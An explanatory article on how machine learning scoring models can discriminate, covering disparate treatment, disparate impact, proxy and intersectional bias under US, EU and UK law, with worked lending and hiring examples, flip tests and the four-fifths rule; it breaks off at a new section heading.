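# Disparate treatment, disparate impact, proxy discrimination and intersectional bias in machine learning models

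## How a model's decisions can discriminate

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use scores from machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical treatment. Legally, such a decision discriminates when it treats someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, or when a rule applied to everyone unjustifiably harms a particular group. Much of the law on this is older than the technology. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers discrimination in lending, dates from the 1970s. A computer derives a machine learning model's decision rule from records of earlier cases, rather than a person writing it by hand, and the organisation using the model may not know which facts about an applicant raise or lower the score.

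### From past cases to a decision

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay can start from its files on past borrowers. Each file contains inputs, which are facts the lender knew when the person applied, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. It also contains a label, which is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure searches the files for combinations of inputs that went together with repayment and turns them into a formula, which is the model. When a new person applies, the lender enters their inputs and gets a score, such as an estimated repayment probability of 0.83.

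To turn scores into decisions, the lender chooses a threshold, perhaps 0.80, and approves the applicants who reach it. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, and it depends on the threshold as much as on the model. Suppose that 90% of men and 85% of women score at least 0.50, while only 40% of men and 20% of women score at least 0.80. If the lender raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, women's selection rate drops from about 94% of men's to 50%, even though the model hasn't changed.

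Developers often report a model's quality as its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the score threshold for approval, so two lenders can use the same model, report the same AUC and approve very different shares of women.

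People make several choices before they set the threshold, and each can put a group at a disadvantage. One is the choice of label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that wants a model to find "good" employees and must first define "good". If the company chooses employees who are rarely late, and if people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and so are late more often, the model will rate them lower even when they do the job better than their colleagues. A lender faces a similar choice between "repaid in full" and "never missed a payment", since a borrower with an irregular income may miss payments but still repay the whole loan.

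Past records can also contain past discrimination. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applicants based on its admission files from earlier years. The staff who had made those admissions had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their pattern. Other records cover some groups of people more fully than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a feedback loop in policing, in which officers who watch one neighbourhood more closely record more crime there, and the records then seem to justify sending more officers. Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they approved the loan, so if a bank has turned away most applicants from some group for years, its files contain little evidence on whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

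The choice of inputs can also lead a model to discriminate. Nobody can record everything about an applicant, so an organisation picks a few facts that are cheap to collect. An employer that looks for graduates of famous and expensive universities may screen out racial groups whose members seldom attend them.

Often a person sees the model's score and makes the final decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius treats many of the discrimination risks as similar for fully and partly automated decisions, because staff may lack the time or skill to question a computer's recommendation, and some follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

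### One lender, four ideas

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The law sometimes allows a model to use a protected attribute as an input. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders, with limited exceptions, from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. But it allows them to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for it.

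Now suppose the lender's model takes sex as an input and gives women lower scores than men with the same income, debts and work history. This is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It can happen even if the lender has no hostility toward women. The Stanford AI Lab's blog series on discrimination law for machine learning researchers gives an extreme example, in which a bank must predict its customers' incomes knowing only their gender. Because men earn more on average, the bank makes smaller errors by predicting the male average for every man and the female average for every woman than by predicting the overall average for everyone. Training rewards smaller errors, so the model learns to rely on gender.

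Suppose instead that the lender does not consider sex but refuses anyone who has not been continuously employed for the last five years. The rule is the same for all applicants, but it excludes far more women than men because women more often interrupt their careers to raise children. This is disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. It is unlawful unless the practice is adequately justified.

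European and UK lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. The EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC*, on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services, defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* defines both terms similarly for most of its nine protected characteristics.

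The lender could also omit sex and add an input that reveals it, such as shopping records. The US retailer Target reportedly used purchases of around 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score that identified pregnant customers with reasonable accuracy. Target wanted the score for advertising, but Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that another organisation could use such a prediction to discriminate, and that the women affected would have trouble discovering it. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute, and proxy discrimination is discrimination through a proxy. Proxies are the main reason a lender cannot make its model fair just by deleting the column for sex.

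Scholars and regulators disagree about how to classify proxy discrimination. If a bank scores applicants by postcode in order to keep out Black customers, the case looks like disparate treatment. If the training procedure selects the same postcode because its residents defaulted more often in the past, nobody intended to discriminate, and the case looks more like disparate impact, in which a neutral rule has unequal results. Under the current US credit regulation, according to the CFPB, the statute prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies only where someone designed or applied them with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people for a protected characteristic. A correlation that the training procedure found by itself would seldom meet that condition.

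Intersectional discrimination is discrimination against an intersectional subgroup, a group defined by two or more protected attributes together. Suppose 400 white men, 400 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply to the lender, and it approves 200, 220, 70 and 20 of them respectively. The selection rate is 48% for women and 54% for men, and 45% for Black applicants and 52.5% for white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and then race would see two moderate gaps and might well pass the model. Yet the lender has approved only 20% of Black women, against 50% or more of every other group. The higher approval rates for white women (55%) and Black men (70%) raise the averages for women and for Black applicants, which hides the low rate for Black women.

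Disparate treatment and disparate impact are legal categories with their own tests and defences, and people disagree about which one covers proxy discrimination. Intersectional discrimination concerns which groups are compared, so it can occur in any of these forms. The lender's model might take race and sex as inputs and deduct points only where an applicant is both Black and female. The rule on unbroken employment might exclude Black women more than anyone else, and a postcode combined with a shopping record might identify them almost as well as asking applicants their race and sex. Some statutes do not yet fully address intersectional discrimination. The *Equality Act 2010* contains a section on less favourable treatment because of a combination of two characteristics, but as of April 2026 no government had brought it into force.

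In the United States, the law that applies to the lender currently depends on the purpose of the loan. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's page on its credit discrimination rules, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed disparate impact from those rules. The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise this kind of liability. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act was passed, and that the change took effect on July 21, 2026.

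The change does not affect the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, or the laws of states such as New Jersey that recognise disparate impact, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. On the bureau's reading, a rule on unbroken employment could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim in a mortgage model but not in a car-loan model. That reading is before a court in a suit that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

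### Discrimination, bias and difference

"Bias", "disparity" and "discrimination" can mean very different things, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably. For example, suppose a lender scores 100 men and 100 women, giving each person a repayment probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and approves everyone with 0.8. Eighty of the men and 50 of the women get the higher score. Suppose also that the scores are right on average in both groups, so that 80% of the people with the higher score would repay if they got the loan, and 20% of those with the lower score would.

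| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, among the approved | 64 | 40 |
| Would repay, among the refused | 4 | 10 |
| Share of all good borrowers whom the lender refuses | 6% | 20% |

The two groups' selection rates differ, at 80% and 50%. We should expect some difference from any score, because scores are meant to tell applicants apart. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses the neutral word "differentiation" for this and reserves "discrimination" for what is objectionable or illegal.

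In statistics, "bias" means systematic error, and whether the lender's score is biased depends on which error one measures. A score of 0.8 means the same for a man as for a woman, so the score is unbiased by the standard statisticians call calibration. But among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refuses women at more than three times the rate of men.

The best-known dispute over a model's fairness concerns COMPAS, a system that some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed that the system was unfair. The two sides differed mainly over which standard of fairness to apply, and no adjustment to the model could have satisfied both standards. As Zuiderveen Borgesius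 reports, statisticians have shown that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot also have equal error rates for both groups unless it predicts every case perfectly.

The figures in the table are not enough to determine whether the lender has discriminated in law. The lender has discriminated if the women's scores are lower because they are women. If a neutral criterion produced the gap, and the law recognises disparate impact, the answer depends on whether the lender can justify the criterion. Statistical bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination. A model that overstates every applicant's chance of repayment by five points is biased but discriminates against nobody. The bank's predictions of income are more accurate because they use gender, but a US lender that scored applicants this way would still break the rule against considering sex. Accuracy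 is also only as good as the label it is measured against. The medical school's program faithfully copied the decisions in its files, which were themselves discriminatory.

Discrimination law does not cover some treatment that many people would call unfair. A model can sort people into classes that no legislator thought of and that do not correlate with any protected attribute. Most discrimination statutes then do not apply, even if the sorting reinforces social inequality.

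Where the law does apply, the person affected may never learn of the discrimination. A woman who is refused a loan on a bank's website sees no reason for the refusal and cannot see how many other women were refused, because the bank holds the records.

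## Disparate treatment: when a model uses a protected trait

Much of the US law on disparate treatment comes from employment cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" that person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Someone who sues for disparate treatment must show that the employer treated them worse than others in a similar position, that a protected attribute was a cause, and that the employer acted intentionally. These requirements, which judges developed for human managers, are harder to apply when the employer relies on a model.

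### The but-for test

A protected attribute is a "but-for" cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. A decision can have several but-for causes. If a collision happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, each driver's action may be a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot escape liability just by naming another factor that contributed to the decision.

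A Georgia county fired Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. It reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has fired him partly because of his sex.

The test protects individuals, so treating men and women equally as groups is no defence. The Court relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer made women pay more into their pension fund than men because women live longer on average. In effect, the employer was using a predictive model with sex as an input. Its statistics appeared to be accurate, and nobody accused it of hostility toward women, but it still broke the law because any woman might pay the larger contributions and die as early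 as a man.

### The flip test

Analysts can apply the same idea to a model with a flip test. They change only the protected attribute in a person's record and compare the two scores.

Suppose an employer's model starts every applicant at 50 points. It adds 4 points for each year of experience, up to ten years, and 10 points for a professional certificate. It deducts 5 points if the applicant is a woman. Applicants with at least 80 points get an interview.

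| Applicant | Experience | Certificate | Score | Score after flip | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 years | Yes | 79 | 84 | Yes, to an interview |
| Bella | 9 years | Yes | 91 | 96 | No, interview either way |
| Carla | 3 years | No | 57 | 62 | No, refusal either way |
| David | 5 years | Yes | 80 | 75 | Yes, to a refusal |

The flip moves every score by 5 points, but it changes the decision only for applicants near the threshold. Ana's sex is a but-for cause of her rejection, while Carla's is not, because the employer would have rejected her anyway. Carla may still have a claim, since Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to let plaintiffs win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor". An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway can avoid paying damages.

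Outsiders who cannot see a model's inputs can sometimes run a similar test by experiment. The Stanford AI Lab describes a study by Datta and colleagues, who created 1,000 new browser instances and randomly set the gender in Google's ad settings to male or female. The browsers visited the same 100 employment websites, then collected the ads Google showed them on a newspaper's site. The "male" browsers received an ad about changing careers 1,816 times, and the "female" ones 311 times. Because the browsers' histories were otherwise alike, the gender setting probably explains the difference. The experiment cannot show whether the advertiser or Google's model was responsible.

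The flip test works well for an input with its own separate effect on the score. It is less clear how to apply the test when a person of the other sex would also have had different values for other inputs. Suppose the employer removes sex from its model. The flip test will now show no difference for anyone, because a model can't respond to an attribute it doesn't receive. Consider a woman with a certificate and four years of experience, who scores 76. She spent two years at home with a child, and we might think a man in her position would have kept working. If we change only her sex, her score stays at 76 and the employer rejects her. If we also add the two years of experience, she scores 84 and gets an interview.

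The Stanford AI Lab lists several objections to such counterfactuals. Some researchers argue that we cannot define what the same person would have been like with a different race or sex. Others point out that people have their race and sex from conception, so an analyst who holds later facts such as experience constant may remove part of the effect the test is supposed to measure. Working out which of those facts would have changed requires strong assumptions about how the data arose.

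The employers in *Bostock* raised a version of this problem. They argued that imagining Bostock as a woman attracted to men changes his sexual orientation as well as his sex. They said he should instead be compared with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. The U.S. Supreme Court answered with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. By the *Bostock* employers' logic, a woman rejected as a mechanic should be compared with a man who applies to be a secretary, and she would have no claim because he would be rejected too.

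This reasoning affects how to run flip tests. Suppose a record contains the applicant's sex, the partner's sex and a column marking same-sex couples. If an analyst changes only the applicant's sex, the record contradicts itself, and the test may show no difference even if the model penalises gay applicants. The Court's approach suggests that the analyst should also update the same-sex column. It does not settle how to treat experience, which a person's sex can influence but does not define.

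### Thresholds and interactions

An employer can use a protected attribute even if its model does not. Suppose the model ignores sex, but the employer interviews men who score at least 80 and women who score at least 85. A woman who scores 82 would get an interview if she were a man. A flip test of the model alone would not detect this, so the analyst needs to test the whole procedure, including the thresholds.

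An employer might instead lower the threshold for women to 75 to interview more of them. Under the reasoning in *Manhart*, wanting to make the groups more equal does not excuse treating an individual differently because of sex, so a man with 78 points could object. He would not face a higher standard of proof than a woman. As the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court unanimously held in June 2025 that courts cannot demand extra evidence from plaintiffs who belong to a majority group. However, the federal employment manual that the Stanford AI Lab summarises lists affirmative action plans as a possible defence, provided the plan is a reasoned programme to overcome past barriers and lasts only as long as necessary.

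The effect of sex on a score can also depend on another input. Suppose a model gives otherwise identical applicants 80 points if they are men, 84 if they are women without young children, and 70 if they are women with young children. If a quarter of the women have young children, women average 80.5 points, slightly more than men. A flip test on an applicant without young children would also suggest that the model favours women. Only a test on applicants with young children would reveal the 10-point penalty for women in that group.

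The Supreme Court considered a similar rule, applied by people, in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). The company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. It argued unsuccessfully that its decisions depended on parenthood as well as sex, and that it tended to favour women overall. The same reasoning would apply to a model that deducts points only from women of a particular race.

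### Purpose and masking

Public bodies must also comply with the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which prohibits neutral rules with unequal results only if they have a discriminatory purpose. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a job-related employment test that white candidates passed at a higher rate than Black candidates. Nobody had shown that racial discrimination played a part in creating the test.

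The U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) defines discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts ranked all veterans who passed a civil service exam above all other candidates. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score on a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans. A lower-scoring veteran eventually got the job. Legislators surely knew that most veterans were men, but the Court upheld the law. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a rule at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Foreseeable harm can support an inference of purpose but does not prove it.

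Two justices thought the rule was not intended to favour men, since it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as 3 million women. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that legislators who want to help one group may also want to hold back another. To determine whether legislators had that second aim, he would have courts consider how inevitable the harm was and what alternatives were available.

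A public agency might adopt a hiring model because it predicts performance well, while knowing that the model rejects more women. Under the reasoning in *Feeney*, the agency would be acting in spite of the harm. If it chose the same model in order to reject more women, it would be acting because of the harm. Testing the model could not distinguish the two cases, because the formula and the scores would be identical.

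Choosing neutral inputs to exclude a group is called masking. For example, a developer who wants to exclude women might try dozens of inputs and keep those that lower women's scores, such as career breaks and part-time work. Sex would not appear in any record and the model would pass every flip test, but choosing inputs this way would still be disparate treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Feeney* that a neutral classification that is an obvious pretext for racial discrimination receives the same scrutiny as an openly racial one. In *Bostock*, the Court gave the example of an application form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box violates Title VII, even without learning any applicant's race or religion.

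It is hard to prove that the developer had this aim. Emails or discarded versions of the model might reveal it, and so might very lopsided results. The Court noted in *Feeney* that if a law's impact had no plausible neutral explanation, the impact itself would show that the law was not really neutral.

An auto-repair company that grants franchises only to Christians turned down Evan Domanic, who is Jewish by both religion and ethnicity. Domanic sued under a statute that covers racial but not religious discrimination. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the claim would have gone to a jury if there had been any evidence that the policy was a façade for ethnic discrimination. The court found none, so Domanic lost.

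### Proving a hidden reason

Because direct evidence is rare, courts let plaintiffs prove intent indirectly. The usual procedure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a Black civil rights activist, had engaged in illegal activity while protesting against his discharge by the company and its hiring practices. When the company later advertised for workers, it rejected his application and gave this activity as the reason. The Court set out three steps:

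1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected him but kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant can then try to show that this reason is a pretext. Green could do so by showing that the company had kept or hired white workers who took part in similar illegal acts.

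Courts have extended this framework to other attributes and to housing and contract cases, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It is meant for circumstantial evidence, so an applicant who could point to a deduction for women in the employer's formula might not need it. Justice Thomas has criticised the framework as confusing and without basis in the text of Title VII. But it remains in use, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court turned down a former medical school dean's request to reconsider it (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*).

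An employer that uses a model can easily answer at the second step that the applicant scored 79 and the threshold was 80. The third step becomes harder for the applicant. A human manager may treat two similar people differently, so the applicant can look for someone of another race who had the same record but got the job. But a fixed model that does not use race as an input gives identical scores to people with identical records, so the applicant will find no such person unless staff overrode the scores. The applicant would instead need evidence about how the employer chose the inputs, the label and the threshold.

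### Whose intent counts

A training procedure has no intentions, so if it produces a model that deducts points from women because this improves its predictions, courts still have to decide whether any person intended the deduction. None of the cases above involved a rule that a computer had derived from data.

The developer could be considered responsible because it chose the inputs and the label. But Title VII holds employers responsible for their hiring decisions, and an employer may have bought its model from another company. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that organisations using AI rarely make all the relevant choices themselves, and that the effects of early design choices may not become apparent until the system is in use.

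The case for holding an employer responsible is strongest if the employer knows that sex is an input. It is then deliberately applying a rule based on sex, as the employer in *Manhart* did, and it doesn't matter whether the rule is statistically useful. An employer who never looked inside the model has a better defence. The Court did not consider such an employer in *Bostock*. It said that an employer is liable for a rule based on sex "whatever he might know or not know about individual applicants", but the employer in its example knew what the rule was.

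According to the Stanford AI Lab, direct evidence of motive includes an employer's failure to correct a practice that it knew or should have known was discriminatory. The Lab suggests that a company could create such evidence by building a hiring tool on a language model that it knows contains stereotypes. At least in constitutional cases, *Feeney* supports the narrower view that harming women is not necessarily a public agency's purpose when it keeps a model with neutral inputs for its accuracy, even if the agency knows about the harm.

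Advertising platforms divide responsibility further. After several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender or age. The Stanford AI Lab points out that the platform's own model might still use gender to find the best audience for an ad. If that excluded women, the advertiser would not have chosen to exclude them, and perhaps nobody at Facebook would have either.

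*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars see no disparate treatment under US law if sex is not an input and nobody selected the other inputs for their effect on women. The Stanford AI Lab is less willing to rule it out, because a model can infer protected attributes from other inputs. The majority view fits *Feeney* better, because a model's reliance on inferred sex does not show that any person wanted women to score lower. On this view, rejected applicants must rely on disparate impact, which the federal credit rules no longer recognise.

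### Direct discrimination in Europe and the UK

Under European law, direct discrimination requires neither intent nor moral blame, as Weerts and colleagues explain. In *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy discriminates directly on grounds of sex, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. On this reasoning, an employer whose model penalises pregnant applicants could be liable even if the model learned the pattern in training and nobody at the company knew of it.

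EU law also covers decisions in which a protected attribute consciously or subconsciously influenced a person's thinking. Weerts and colleagues doubt that courts can easily extend this rule to models, because judges have decided such cases intuitively, without developing a clear test.

Organisations can rarely justify direct discrimination. Suppose a ride-hailing company checks drivers' identities with facial recognition software that makes more errors for some groups. In a case of indirect discrimination, the company could argue that the software is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. If a court found the discrimination was direct, the company generally could not use this defence.

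UK law is similar. Weerts and colleagues use the more detailed reasoning of UK courts to interpret EU decisions, because the two systems have developed in parallel for decades.

Some inputs correlate with sex without being inextricably linked to it. Women can be veterans and men can take career breaks, so penalising non-veterans or people with career breaks looks more like indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice has sometimes been inconsistent about which links are close enough for direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that even where the link is clear, the claimant must also show that the model used the input in a way that led to worse treatment.

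## Disparate impact: the legal test and the statistics

A woman rejected by an employer's model can challenge the model's results even if she cannot show that the model used her sex or that anyone chose its inputs to exclude women. US courts have heard employment discrimination claims based on results since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965 Duke Power employed Black workers at the plant only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When the company dropped this restriction, it required a high school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside the labour department to pass two aptitude tests. Existing employees without a diploma could later qualify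 for most of the better jobs by passing a general intelligence test and a test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so the tests would have excluded about half of all graduates.

The 1960 census found that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

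The appeals court allowed the requirements because it saw no sign that Duke Power had adopted them to discriminate. The US Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that the company may have meant well, since it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But it held that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". A requirement that excludes Black workers is unlawful unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance.

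Duke Power could not show this. It had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and a vice president testified only that the company expected them to improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas, hired before the diploma rule, were doing their jobs well and won promotions in proportion to their numbers. The Court required that a test measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". It did not forbid testing or tell employers to prefer less qualified applicants.

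### The three steps

Later decisions turned *Griggs* into a three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, an account by a coalition that supports the doctrine, traces this history. In employment cases the steps are:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
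2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The first step can be difficult when a model is only part of the process. Suppose a model ranks candidates on a recruitment website and recruiters then choose whom to contact. If few women get interviews, the cause may be the ranking or the recruiters' choices. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a claim fails if the same disparity would have existed without the challenged practice, so the applicant needs figures for each stage. Congress made an exception that lets an applicant challenge a process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of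 inputs into one score might qualify, although an applicant could also treat the model itself as the practice.

At the second step, the employer needs evidence that its selection procedure is related to the job. The EEOC's 1970 guidelines called for data showing that a test predicts, or correlates with, important parts of the work. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, required a formal validation study when a selection procedure had an adverse impact. Such a study might compare employees' test scores with later measures of their performance.

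A high AUC does not by itself show that a hiring model is job-related. If a model accurately predicts which employees will stay for two years, the employer must still show that length of service matters in the job. The label may also reflect prejudice, as the medical school's admission decisions did.

Courts also check whether an organisation's stated reasons match its conduct. The Stanford AI Lab describes a challenge to Alabama's decision to offer its driving licence exam only in English, under similar rules for recipients of federal money. The state cited road safety, the integrity of the exam and cost. A trial court found no evidence that non-English speakers drove more dangerously. The state accepted licences they had obtained elsewhere, and had previously offered the exam in fourteen languages without difficulty. The court rejected the state's reasons, and an appeals court agreed. In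 2001 the Supreme Court ended the case on a different ground, that private individuals could not sue to enforce those rules.

At the third step, an applicant who challenges a model can try to identify another model of similar accuracy with less disparate impact.

### Proportionality in Europe

EU law on indirect discrimination combines the second and third steps. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must show that its practice pursues a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. A practice is appropriate if it helps achieve the aim, and necessary if no less harmful practice would work as well. Courts may also ask whether the harm is out of proportion to the benefit.

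In an American case against the lender that refuses anyone without five years of unbroken employment, the applicant would have to propose an alternative, such as counting total years of work, and show that it would serve the lender about as well. In a European case, the lender would have to explain why it could not use that alternative.

Weighing harm against benefit can also change the outcome. Suppose an employer's new model raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 but lowers women's selection rate from 90% to 70% of men's. If no other model reaches 0.81, an American employer has a reasonable argument at the third step. A European court could still decide that such a small gain doesn't justify the harm.

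EU law has no numerical threshold for a disparity. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought the gap did not look considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. A claimant does not always need statistics, because the EU directives also cover criteria that would put a group at a particular disadvantage.

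### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

American analysts usually start with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Guidelines, federal agencies generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratios in *Griggs*, about 0.35 for the diploma requirement and 0.10 for the tests, would have been far below that threshold.

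The rule never settled a case by itself, and it is losing its official status in employment. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, also reports that the commission approved a final rule. Title VII liability for disparate impact remains. Before the vote, the National Law Review reported that the change was projected to take effect in January 2027 and that the EEOC believed it would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own regulations, after the Justice Department issued an opinion that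 they were unconstitutional.

A ratio can be low by chance, especially when there are few applicants. A significance test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if both groups had the same probability of selection. For two selection rates, the usual test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The denominator is the typical size of a gap due to chance. With equal probabilities of selection, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

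Suppose a large employer selects 200 of 400 men and 105 of 300 women. That is 305 of 700 people overall, so p is 0.436 and the denominator is about 0.038. The selection rates for men and women differ by 0.15, which is about 4.0 times the denominator. The table compares this employer with a small one that has the same selection rates, and with a national recruitment platform whose rates for men and women are almost equal.

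| | Large employer | Small employer | National platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) |
| Women selected | 105 of 300 (35%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 49,000 of 100,000 (49%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| z | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | About 1 in 13,000 | About 27% | About 1 in 130,000 |
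| Additional women selected at the men's rate | 45 | 3 | 1,000 |

The large employer has a big disparity that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small employer has the same impact ratio, but chance could easily explain its disparity. If the small employer had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The platform's gap is almost certainly real but amounts to one percentage point.

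The impact ratio measures the size of an effect, while z also depends on the amount of data. If the small employer had ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be about 3.5. A company that scores millions of people will find almost any difference statistically significant. An analyst should therefore report both measures, or give the gap with a margin of error. For the large employer, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 22 percentage points in favour of men. For the small employer, it runs from 41 points in favour of men to 11 in favour of women.

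A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the small employer treats women fairly. If its true selection rates were 50% for men and 35% for women, a test with 40 men and 20 women would detect the difference less than one time in five. Combining several years of data would make the difference easier to detect, if the employer used the same model and threshold throughout.

The Leadership Conference describes the usual legal standard as a less than 5% probability that the disparity occurred by chance. More precisely, the 5% refers to the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if chance were the only factor, not the probability that chance caused the gap. A statistically significant result also doesn't identify the cause. Courts have avoided a fixed cut-off for the size of a disparity, and the Stanford AI Lab cites several courts that decide case by case.

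When most people get the favourable decision, the impact ratio can also be close to 1 even if refusal rates differ greatly. If a lender approves 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but the lender refuses women five times as often as men (10% versus 2%).

### What selection rates miss

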